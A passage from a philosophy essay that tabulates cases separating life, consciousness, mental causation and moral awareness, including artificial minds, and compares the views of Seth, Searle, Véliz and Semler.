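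Philosophers called motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least slightly motivated to do it. Severe depression seems to be a counterexample, because a depressed woman may be sure that she ought to visit her mother and feel no inclination to go. Even if she is a counterexample, her judgement can still affect what she thinks next.

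### A ladder or a looser set of dependencies

In the table, "actual" means there seem to be real examples, and "disputed" means philosophers disagree about whether examples exist or could exist.

| Separation | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Life without consciousness | A patient who has permanently lost consciousness | Actual, unless the patient has feelings nobody can detect |
| Consciousness without life | A person whose brain and body are entirely artificial | Disputed |
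| Consciousness without mental causation | A cook whose pain has no effects | Disputed |
| Mental causation by an unconscious state | A cook's belief about where the salt is | Actual, if such beliefs count as mental |
| Mental causation without any consciousness | A robot that has beliefs but no experiences | Disputed |
| Mental causation without moral awareness | A six-month-old baby | Probably actual |
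| Moral awareness without sentience | Semler's robot | Disputed |
| Moral awareness without mental causation | A soul that watches the world but never affects it | Only imagined |

If Seth, Searle and Véliz were all correct, each achievement would more or less require the ones before it. Only living things could be conscious, only beings capable of consciousness could have mental states, and only sentient beings could be moral agents. However, a conscious creature that felt neither pleasure nor pain would lack what Véliz thinks moral agency requires.

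Someone who agreed with Semler, and with functionalists about beliefs and experience, would reject most of these requirements. On this view, a machine might be conscious without being alive, and another might make moral judgements without being alive or conscious. But its judgements would still have to affect what it later thought or did. Mental causation is therefore the only requirement for moral awareness that both sides could accept, though an epiphenomenalist about judgements would reject even that.
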